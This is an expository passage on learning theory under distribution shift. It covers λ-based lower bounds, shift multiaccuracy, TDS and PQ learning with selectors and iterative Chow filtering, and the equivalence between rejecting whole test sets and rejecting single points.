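The guarantees for noisy labels in the previous section all depend on λ, the smallest sum of training and test error that any single function in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

### Two worlds with the same visible data

Suppose a halfspace f labels every training point correctly, and the test points follow the same marginal as the training points. The correct test labels could either all match f's or all be the opposite. The learner sees only training examples and unlabelled test points, which look the same in both cases, so it must behave the same way in both.

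By completeness, the learner accepts. In the first world, λ = 0, so its hypothesis must disagree with f on at most an ε share of the points. In the second world, the same hypothesis is wrong on at least a 1 − ε share, and λ = 1 because every function errs on each point in either training or testing. A guarantee of 0.8·λ + ε would be false whenever ε is below 0.1, and the same argument works for any factor below 1.

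Klivans and colleagues call this case contrived, since the training data contain no useful information about the test labels. But a milder version leads to the same conclusion. Let g be a halfspace that disagrees with f on 10% of the points, and suppose the test labels in the second world come from g. Any function's disagreements with f and with g add up to at least 10%, so λ is exactly 10%. The learner must still return a hypothesis within ε of f, so the hypothesis has a test error of at least 10% − ε in the second world. More data of the same kind cannot help, but labels for 100 test patients would, because the hypothesis would misclassify about ten of those patients in the second world and almost none in the first.

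Researchers in domain adaptation often assume covariate shift, meaning that the marginal may change but the same point gets the same label in training and testing. This assumption excludes both examples, but λ is still needed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a 2010 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues showing that a learner's error can exceed 1/2 even with covariate shift and marginals that the class can hardly distinguish. For example, let the training points be the even numbers up to 1,000, all labelled +1, and the test points the odd numbers, all labelled −1. Every cut-off splits the two sets in almost the same proportions. The rule "always +1" has training error 0 and test error 1, and λ is about 1.

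A companion theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ also do not guarantee low test error if the marginals differ too much. In the earlier example of a halfspace with threshold 4, λ is 0, but the rule learned from the training data is wrong for half of the second hospital's patients.

### The classical bound

A standard bound in domain adaptation combines these two requirements. For any hypothesis h,

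test error of h ≤ training error of h + λ + disc(h),

where disc(h) is the localized discrepancy from the previous section, the largest value of P_test(h ≠ f) − P_train(h ≠ f), taken here over all functions f in the class.

We can measure the first term on held-out training examples. The last term involves no labels, so unlabelled points from both distributions are enough to estimate it. For halfspaces, the number of points needed grows only linearly with d, but computing the term can be intractable, so the testers of Chandrasekaran and colleagues either certify that the term is small or reject. From the training data, we can tell only that λ is at least opt, since no function in the class has a lower training error.

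Giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test points can make the two measurable terms small, but Stavropoulos warns that it can also increase λ without limit. Suppose 95% of the training labels follow f, and the other 5% come from a clinic whose patients look just like the second hospital's but whose labels are all reversed. If f is correct at the second hospital, λ is at most 5%. If a learner puts all its weight on the clinic's examples, λ rises to 100%. The learner can then output −f, which makes both measurable terms (training error and discrepancy) 0 but has a test error of 100%.

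### Why the usual guarantee is too weak

TDS learners avoid this problem by leaving the training distribution unchanged, but their guarantee of λ + opt + ε also has a weakness.

Suppose that the training and test distributions are the same, including the labels, and that opt = 0.05. The best function errs on 5% of each distribution, so λ = 0.10 and the TDS learner guarantees error at most 0.15 + ε. An ordinary agnostic learner guarantees at most 0.05 + ε on the same data. Without a shift, the TDS guarantee is always 3·opt + ε.

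The factor of 3 also makes it hard to determine how much time TDS learning takes. SQ algorithms need time d^Ω(1/ε²) to agnostically learn halfspaces under the Gaussian, but only if the error must be opt + ε. As Stavropoulos notes, an algorithm by Daniely reaches (1 + μ)·opt + ε in polynomial time for any constant μ > 0. The known hardness of agnostic learning therefore gives no lower bound on the running time of a learner allowed error 3·opt + ε.

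The guarantee includes opt because its proof bounds how often h disagrees in training with f*, the function that achieves λ, by adding their training errors. Two rules that each err on 5% of the examples may disagree on 10%. To avoid the added opt, h would have to disagree with f* no more often than the training labels do.

A rule that gives each point a fixed label cannot always achieve this. Suppose f and g differ only on one patient profile, shared by 10% of the patients at each hospital. In training, half of the patients with this profile have the label +1, and f and g are right about everyone else. Then opt is 5%, and if the test labels follow either f or g, λ is also 5%. A rule with a fixed label for this profile errs on 10% of patients in one of the two cases, which equals λ + opt. A rule that flips a coin for each patient with this profile errs on 5% in both cases, which equals λ.

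Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, uses the same kind of example to explain why randomized rules do better under adversarial noise. If an adversary corrupts a share η of the labels, no learner that outputs a fixed rule can guarantee error below 2η against the true function, but a randomized rule can reach η + ε. The earlier 2η limit for contaminated training data also applies only to fixed rules. When the learner knows the marginal, Blanc's randomized rule reaches η + ε under contamination too, though Blanc gives no efficient algorithm for finding it.

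### Shift multiaccuracy

In November 2026, Stavropoulos proposed a new way to measure a hypothesis under distribution shift. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

SMAE(h) = the largest value of P_test(h ≠ f) − P_train(y ≠ f) over all f in the class.

If this quantity is at most ε, then h disagrees with each f on the test points at most ε more often than the training labels disagree with f. The definition uses no test labels. Replacing P_test with P_train in the first term gives the ordinary multiaccuracy error, MAE(h), which comes from complexity theory and algorithmic fairness research.

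Two inequalities connect the new measure to the test error:

- SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc(h). Moving from the training points to the test points increases the disagreement between h and any f by at most disc(h).
- Test error of h ≤ SMAE(h) + λ. When h is wrong on a test point, either f* is also wrong there or h disagrees with f*. The second event has probability at most SMAE(h) plus the training error of f*, and the two errors of f* add up to λ.

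Together they give

test error of h ≤ λ + MAE(h) + disc(h).

This is never weaker than the classical bound, because MAE(h) is at most the training error of h. It can be much stronger, because MAE(h) can be close to 0 even when the labels are noisy. If 70% of patients with some profile are ill, a rule that calls each of them ill with probability 70% imitates the real labels. Doing this for every profile would give MAE(h) = 0. Nobody can learn all these probabilities, but it is enough that no function in the class can distinguish the rule's labels from the real ones. A known method finds such a rule by repeatedly using an agnostic learner to look for a function that correlates with the remaining difference between the two, and correcting the rule each time.

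In the example with opt = 0.05 and no shift, the guarantee falls from 0.15 + ε to 0.10 + ε. This is still twice what an agnostic learner guarantees, and a perfect imitator can have an error close to it. Suppose the labels come from a halfspace and noise flips 5% of them at random. A rule that also flips 5% of the halfspace's labels at random has MAE 0, but it disagrees with fresh labels 2 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 9.5% of the time, while the halfspace itself would err only 5% of the time. Imitation protects against changes in the labels, but it can increase error when the labels have not changed.

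Stavropoulos also proves that SMAE(h) equals the largest possible value of the test error minus λ over all labellings of the test distribution. The second inequality shows that SMAE(h) is at least this large. Some labelling reaches SMAE(h). Suppose the function f with the largest difference in the definition labels the test points. Then f has no test error, so λ is at most its training error, and the test error of h is P_test(h ≠ f). Hence, if SMAE(h) exceeds ε, some set of test labels makes the error of h exceed λ + ε.

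In the new version of TDS learning, the learner may accept only if SMAE(h) ≤ ε. The completeness condition is unchanged. The existing algorithms need only a different training phase, which must find a hypothesis with small MAE instead of small training error. The test of Chow parameters then certifies the discrepancy as before, so learning halfspaces under the Gaussian still takes time d^Õ(1/ε²).

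The learner may have to output a randomized hypothesis, which can give two identical patients different answers. If no single point has much probability, as under the Gaussian, the learner can make the random choices in advance and output a deterministic classifier.

### From imitation back to agnostic learning

When the two marginals are equal, a learner that meets the new condition must find a rule with small MAE on the training distribution. A single rule with small MAE may be no better than guessing, so this shows that the new model is at least as hard as agnostic learning only if such rules help to find accurate ones.

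Suppose the points are strings of 101 random bits, the label is the last bit, and the class contains the functions that depend only on the number of ones. Swapping the first and last bits doesn't change the value of any of these functions, so the rule "predict the first bit" has MAE 0. But the first bit is independent of the label, so the rule errs half the time. Predicting the majority bit, which is a function in the class, errs only 46% of the time. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which some function in the class has correlation 1/2 with the labels, but no processing of a certain multiaccurate rule's output beats guessing.

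*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) overcomes this by calling the multiaccuracy algorithm many times. After each call, the reduction averages the predictors found so far and groups the points by a rounded function of this average. The next predictor must be multiaccurate within every group. In the example, suppose the average so far equals the average of the first 100 bits. Within a group, the number of ones among those bits is fixed, so the total number of ones determines the last bit. A function in the class can now detect any error about the last bit, so the next predictor must get that bit right.

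The multiaccuracy algorithm may work only under one marginal, such as the Gaussian, so the reduction keeps the points outside a group instead of discarding them, and replaces their labels with random ones drawn from the previous predictor. To reach excess error ε in agnostic learning, the reduction calls the algorithm O(1/ε⁵) times, each time with a multiaccuracy error of order ε².

The reduction gives the lower bound for TDS learning. Suppose a TDS learner meets the new condition with excess error ε in time T. When the test points come from the training marginal, it must accept them and return a rule with MAE at most ε. The reduction turns this learner into an agnostic learner with excess error of order √ε, in time polynomial in T and 1/ε. For halfspaces under the Gaussian, SQ algorithms need time d^Ω(1/ε) to reach that excess error. Because the reduction itself can run on statistical queries,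 SQ algorithms also need time d^Ω(1/ε) for TDS learning under the new condition, provided that ε is larger than d^(−c) for some small constant c.

Stavropoulos obtains these bounds under the Gaussian:

| Class | Best algorithm | SQ lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) | d^Ω̃(log k + 1/ε) |
| PTFs of degree q varying in k directions | d^Õ(q⁶k⁵/ε⁴) | d^Ω(q²/ε) |

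For halfspaces at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the exponent of d lies between 100 and 10,000. A reduction that preserved the accuracy would raise the lower bound to d^Ω(1/ε²) and nearly close the gap. The new lower bound does not apply to learners that guarantee only λ + opt + ε.

### How many samples the stronger guarantee needs

The number of samples depends on the Rademacher complexity R_m, as it does in testable learning without a shift. If R_m ≤ ε, then m · poly(1/ε) samples are enough for excess error O(ε). If R_m is at least a large constant times ε, the learner needs Ω(√m) samples. This lower bound assumes that m is at least of order 1/ε² and that the class contains the constant function +1 and the negation of each of its functions.

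Stavropoulos derives both bounds from the results of Bun and colleagues on testing fooling distance. For the upper bound, the learner finds a rule with small MAE and uses tests of fooling distance to certify its discrepancy. For the lower bound, he turns a TDS learner into a fooling-distance test by labelling every training point +1 and using the unknown distribution as the test data. If the learner accepts, comparing its output h with the constant +1 shows that h is almost always +1 on the test points. Comparing h with any other f shows that f gives nearly the same share of −1 labels on both distributions.

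All training labels in this argument are +1, so the lower bound holds even for clean labels. The earlier guarantee for clean labels concerned only functions that fit the training data. The new condition compares h with every function in the class, including those that fit badly, so the learner has to check the test distribution against all of them. The gap between the upper and lower bounds for TDS learning is still quadratic in m, as in the model without a shift, with a further factor polynomial in 1/ε.

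## Rejecting single points instead of the whole test set

A TDS learner either labels every test point or rejects the whole test set. Suppose the second hospital has 10,000 patients to diagnose. The measurements of 9,500 of them follow the same Gaussian distribution as the training data, and the other 500 all have a first measurement of 100. These 500 patients raise the average square of that measurement from 1 to about 501, so a moment test rejects all 10,000.

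The definition allows this because the two marginals differ. In 2024, Goel and colleagues objected that a far smaller shift has the same effect. A learner that checks moments up to degree k can reject a test marginal whose total variation distance from the training marginal is only ε/d^O(k). A hospital whose data always contain a few odd records might never get a diagnosis from such a learner.

A learner can instead reject only the unusual test points. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) defined a model for this, called PQ learning, four years before TDS learning. P is the training distribution and Q is the test distribution.

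### A classifier and a selector

A PQ learner receives the same data as a TDS learner. It outputs a classifier h and a selector, a second rule that accepts or rejects each point. The user applies h to the accepted points and can send the rest to a doctor. The definition limits two rates:

- The error rate is the probability that the selector accepts a test point and h mislabels it.
- The rejection rate is the probability that the selector rejects a training point.

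The original definition requires the two rates to add up to at most ε with high probability for every P and Q, provided that one function in the class labels both distributions correctly.

The definition counts rejections on the training distribution because no learner can guarantee that it will reject few test points. If the second hospital's patients have nothing in common with the first's, the right answer may be to reject them all. The share of rejected test points is still at most the rejection rate on the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the training and test marginals. With a rejection rate of 1% and a distance of 5%, the selector rejects at most 6% of the test points.

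The error rate is a share of all test points, not of the accepted ones. If the selector accepts only 2% of the test points and the error rate is 1%, half of the labels the user sees may be wrong.

In general, the selector has to depend on the test data. A classifier trained on finite data usually makes some rare mistakes, and an adversary who finds one can submit that input thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the remedy with intervals on a line, where the correct label is +1 inside an unknown interval and −1 outside. Suppose every training label is −1. Then the interval must lie in a gap between training points. If the selector rejects all test points in any gap that contains more than 100 of them, and h predicts −1 on the rest, h makes at most 100 mistakes on the points it labels, wherever the interval is.

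The same paper tests the idea on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with a classifier trained on lower-case letters. In one experiment, an adversary finds letters that the classifier gets wrong and repeats them many times in the test set. In the other, the test set mixes lower-case letters with capitals. The selector comes from a variant of the method that ignores labels and searches for points that almost certainly come from the test data. It rejected mostly repeated letters in the first experiment and mostly capitals in the second, and the classifier's accuracy on the rest was high. The first result is more informative, because a selector chosen without test data cannot detect the repetition. But these are small controlled experiments on one data set, and the paper presents them only as a proof of concept.

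### Why early methods were too slow

The main algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose the function h in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples.
2. Look for another function c in the class that agrees with h on nearly all training points but disagrees with it on many of the accepted test points.
3. If there is such a c, reject every point on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

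The correct function f agrees with h on nearly all training points. When no c remains, f must also agree with h on nearly all accepted test points, so h is right about nearly all of them. For halfspaces, with n training and n test examples, the error and rejection rates are of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, compared with d/n for ordinary learning from clean labels. With d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, √(d/n) is 1% and d/n is 0.01%. A matching lower bound shows that the square root is unavoidable.

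*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends this method to sequences of decisions, such as steering a car. The learned policy stops at the first state where it disagrees with one of a small set of other policies that also fit the training demonstrations.

Step 2 is the bottleneck. One way to find c is to build an artificial data set and search for the function that makes the fewest mistakes on it. In this data set, training points have h's labels and accepted test points have the opposite labels. There may be no function that fits all of these labels, so the search is an agnostic learning problem even though the real labels are clean. A Gaussian training marginal does not help, because the artificial data set also contains the test points, which can lie anywhere. According to Goel and colleagues, every PQ algorithm for halfspaces before theirs took time at least 2^(d^Ω(1)),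 even with Gaussian training data.

Adam Kalai and Varun Kanade showed in 2021 that, without distributional assumptions, PQ learning is equivalent in difficulty to reliable learning, in which noise affects only one of the two labels. A reliable learner must almost never give a false +1, and it must find nearly as many of the true +1 points as the best function in the class that gives no false +1. Reliable learning is easier than agnostic learning for some classes, including parities, but it appears intractable for halfspaces.

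Suppose half of all points are +1 and the +1 region is a union of ten halfspaces. One of the ten contains at least a tenth of the +1 points, or 5% of all points, and no −1 points. A reliable learner for halfspaces with a slack of 1% must then correctly label at least 4% of all points +1 and wrongly label at most 1% +1. Its rule has an error of at most 47%, and boosting can combine such weak rules into an accurate one. A fast reliable learner for halfspaces would therefore also learn unions of ten halfspaces or, with the labels swapped, intersections of ten. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning even an intersection of two halfspaces under every marginal.

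### Efficient selectors for well-behaved training data

Goel and colleagues avoided this obstacle by assuming that the training marginal is a known distribution such as the Gaussian. For homogeneous halfspaces with clean labels, the selector only has to reject the disagreement region from TDS learning, which takes polynomial time and no test data. Halfspaces with a threshold take time d^O(log(1/ε)). With noisy labels, the selector comes from spectral outlier removal, and halfspaces take time d^Õ(1/ε⁴).

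Any PQ learner can also be converted into a tolerant TDS learner, which accepts or rejects the test set as a whole but must accept every test marginal within total variation distance θ of the training marginal. The new learner runs the PQ learner with error rate γ and rejection rate η, then measures the share of test points that the selector rejects. If this share is clearly above η + θ, it rejects the test set. Otherwise, it ignores the selector and outputs h for all points.

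When the marginals are within θ of each other, the selector rejects at most a fraction η + θ of the test points, so the test set passes. When the test set passes, h may be wrong on every rejected point and on a further fraction γ of the test points. The total error is therefore at most γ + η + θ + ε, where ε allows for measurement error. With γ = η = 1% and θ = 5%, this bound is 7% + ε.

### Iterative Chow filtering

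Spectral outlier removal needs sandwiching polynomials with a small squared gap, and for several basic classes the only known pairs have very high degree. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, May 2026) replaced this requirement with ordinary sandwiching.

They started from the Chow parameters of h, the averages that an earlier TDS tester compares between training and test data. A selector cannot make these averages match. Suppose the training points are uniform between −1 and 1, the test points are uniform between 0 and 1, and h is +1 for x ≥ 0. A selector that rejects few training points must accept almost all of the test points. But h labels all of those +1, and only half of the training points. The new filter therefore enforces only an upper limit, with a factor R > 1 chosen by the user:

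1. Fit h to the labelled training data by polynomial regression.
2. Delete the test points at which some low-degree polynomial takes an extremely large value despite having a tiny average on the training data.
3. Look separately at the points that h labels +1 and those that it labels −1. In each group, consider the polynomials whose absolute value contributes at most about ε/R to the training average. Find the one that contributes most to the average over the remaining test data. This is a convex optimisation problem.
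4. If the largest contribution is at most ε in both groups, stop.
5. Otherwise, take the polynomial p from step 3 and find a cut-off τ such that the group's points with |p| > τ make up at least R times as large a share of the test data as of the training data. Delete those test points and return to step 3.

The selector applies all of these deletion rules to any new point.

To see why few mistakes survive, let f* be the function that achieves λ, and call a point a false +1 if h is +1 and f* is −1 there. Sandwiching gives a non-negative polynomial u that is at least 1 wherever f* is −1 and close to 0 elsewhere on average. The contribution of u from accepted test points that h labels +1 is at least the share of false +1s. The filter keeps this contribution below about R times its value on the training data, and that value is close to the training share of false +1s. The same argument covers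 false −1s, so the share of accepted test points on which h and f* disagree is at most about R times the share of training points on which they disagree. Because the proof never squares a polynomial, it depends only on the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials.

With R = 1/η, the rejection rate is at most η and the error rate is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + opt)/η + ε,

where λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of f*, and opt is the lowest training error in the class. With clean labels, this is just ε. With λ_train = 2%, λ_test = 3% and opt = 1%, it is 33% + ε at η = 10% and 9% + ε at η = 50%, so noisy training labels force a choice between many mistakes and many rejections.

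No PQ learner can avoid this choice entirely. Suppose ten groups of patients each make up 1% of the training data and 10% of the test data. All training labels are +1, but the correct label in one unknown group is −1, so λ_train is 1%. A learner that accepts all ten groups and predicts +1 has a test error rate of 10%. Rejecting all ten gives a rejection rate of 10% on the training data, and rejecting five gives an average of 5% for each rate. The two rates always add up to 10%, the square root of λ_train. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a general bound of this form.

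### How rejections grow with the shift

Let r be the share of training points that the selector rejects, r′ the share of test points, and D the total variation distance between the marginals. Every deletion removes at least R times as much of the test data as of the training data, so r is at most r′/R. Since r′ is also at most r + D, it follows that

r ≤ D/(R − 1) and r′ ≤ D·R/(R − 1),

apart from small sampling terms. For R = 10 and D = 5%, the selector rejects at most 0.56% of training points and 5.6% of test points. Without any shift, it rejects almost nothing. However large the shift is, r stays below about 1/R.

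These limits also give a better tolerant TDS learner than the general conversion does. This learner's error is at most λ_test + R(λ_train + opt) + θR/(R − 1) + ε. Suppose λ_test is 0, λ_train + opt is 1% and θ is 5%. With R = 3.2, the bound is about 10.5% + ε, while the general conversion with η = 10% gives 25% + ε.

The largest gains over the 2024 method are in running time. For a fixed error and rejection rate, Chandrasekaran and colleagues report these improvements for PQ learning:

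| Class | Training distribution | Earlier running time | Iterative Chow filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTFs of degree 2 | Uniform on the cube | 2^O(d) | polynomial in d |
| PTFs of any constant degree | Gaussian | 2^poly(d) | polynomial in d |
| Functions of a constant number of halfspaces | Any fixed isotropic log-concave | none known | polynomial in d |
| DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) of size s | Uniform on the cube | d^Õ(√s) | d^O(log² s) |
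| Circuits of depth t with s gates | Uniform on the cube | d^(√s·(log s)^O(t)), formulas only | d^((log s)^O(t)) |

A bound that is polynomial in d can still have an impractically large exponent. For degree-3 PTFs under the Gaussian, the exponent is of order (1/(εη))^4116. The result for DNF formulas is more meaningful because it essentially matches what is known for learning them without shift.

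### The 500 unusual patients

For the second hospital, suppose that one halfspace gives the correct label for every patient, including the 500 unusual ones. With ε = 1%, R = 10 and a tolerance of θ = 5%, the guarantees are roughly as follows:

| Learner | Patients labelled | Wrong labels, at most |
|---|---|---|
| TDS with a moment test | none | none |
| Tolerant TDS | 10,000 | 660 |
| PQ | at least 9,440 | 100 |

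The tolerant learner and the PQ learner can use the same classifier and filter, but the PQ learner also reports which patients it flags as unreliable, while the tolerant learner labels them anyway. The tolerant learner also depends on a good choice of θ. If the user had set θ to 1%, the learner could have rejected all 10,000 patients.

If the value 100 came from misplaced decimal points, the halfspace might be wrong about all 500 records. Then λ_test could be as high as 5%, which would raise both error bounds by five percentage points. The PQ bound would be pessimistic, because the filter detects these records with a polynomial such as x₁² and deletes them.

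Rejecting single points can also be unfair. If the 500 patients belong to a minority that the training data barely cover, the selector leaves that minority without a diagnosis. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning where uneven rejections do harm and recommend collecting more diverse training data instead.

### When one kind of rejection yields the other

A PQ learner easily becomes a TDS learner, but the reverse looks much harder because a TDS learner that rejects does not single out any particular patient. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) nevertheless proves that the two are equivalent in the distribution-free setting. The result requires that the TDS learner work under every training marginal and that a single function in the class label both the training and test distributions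 correctly. The resulting PQ learner takes polynomially more time and has error and rejection rates of O(ε).

If the TDS learner accepts, the selector can accept every point. Suppose instead that the learner rejects at least 2% of the time. It uses m test points, and would reject at most 1% of the time if they were training points. Replacing the test points with training points one at a time therefore changes the acceptance probability by at least one percentage point in total, so some single replacement changes it by at least 0.01/m. With the other points held fixed, the learner becomes a rule that distinguishes a training point from a test point slightly better than chance.

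Many such weak rules together can separate the two sources, but standard boosting fails because it reweights the data. As soon as the TDS learner accepts the reweighted data, it stops producing rules, and its hypothesis may be inaccurate on the original test distribution. The reduction instead splits the space into regions and runs the TDS learner separately on the points in each region. It sends each point through a series of layers and keeps count of how often the rules have guessed "training". Points with equal counts in the same layer share a region, which keeps the number of regions polynomial. A region needs no more splitting in three cases:

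- The TDS learner accepts on the region. The selector accepts these points, and h uses the hypothesis for that region.
- The region holds almost no training points. The selector rejects it, which barely affects the rejection rate.
- The region holds almost no test points. The selector accepts it, and any label will do.

The proof needs a TDS learner that works for every training marginal, because a Gaussian restricted to one region is no longer Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues leave open whether the equivalence holds when the training marginal is fixed. They note that constant-depth circuits on the uniform cube had an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner. Iterative Chow filtering closed that gap the same month, but some other TDS results still have no PQ counterpart.

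Together with the 2021 result on reliable learning, the equivalence gives the first hardness results for distribution-free TDS learning. TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as learning an intersection of on the order of 1/ε halfspaces from clean labels. Since linear programming can learn a halfspace, the difficulty comes entirely from certifying the result on shifted data. The difficulty remains even if every point must lie some distance from the boundary. For ANDs of bits, where this distance is never tiny, an efficient TDS learner would give an efficient algorithm for learning DNF formulas, which decades of work have not produced.

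### Halfspaces with label queries

Klivans and colleagues also found that label queries avoid this hardness. If the learner can query the label of any point before it sees the test data, it can PQ learn halfspaces in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, with no assumption about either marginal. Queries give no comparable advantage in testable learning without a shift.

Adding a constant coordinate to each point makes the halfspace homogeneous. The learner draws its own Gaussian points x, queries their labels y and averages y·x, which gives a close estimate of the true direction w. For a point x of length 1, a small error in this estimate can change the predicted label only if x is close to the boundary. The selector therefore accepts x only when its estimated distance from the boundary is large enough to rule out a mistake.

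Arbitrary training data may lie almost entirely near the boundary. To spread the points out, the algorithm applies a Forster transform, a linear map followed by rescaling every point to length 1, which makes the second moments nearly equal in all directions. At least a 1/(4d) share of the points then lies at distance 1/(2√d) or more from the boundary, whatever w is. If no such map exists, some lower-dimensional subspace contains a disproportionate share of the points, and the algorithm works there first. The algorithm handles the distant points, removes them and repeats the procedure on the rest. After at most 4d·ln(2/ε) rounds, or about 2,100 for d = 100 and ε = 1%, at most an ε/2 share of the training sample remains.

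With high probability over the queries, the resulting classifier is correct on every point the selector accepts, whatever the test distribution. But the queries are about artificial points, so the method suits a rule that someone can evaluate on demand, such as an existing computer program, and not diagnoses of real patients.
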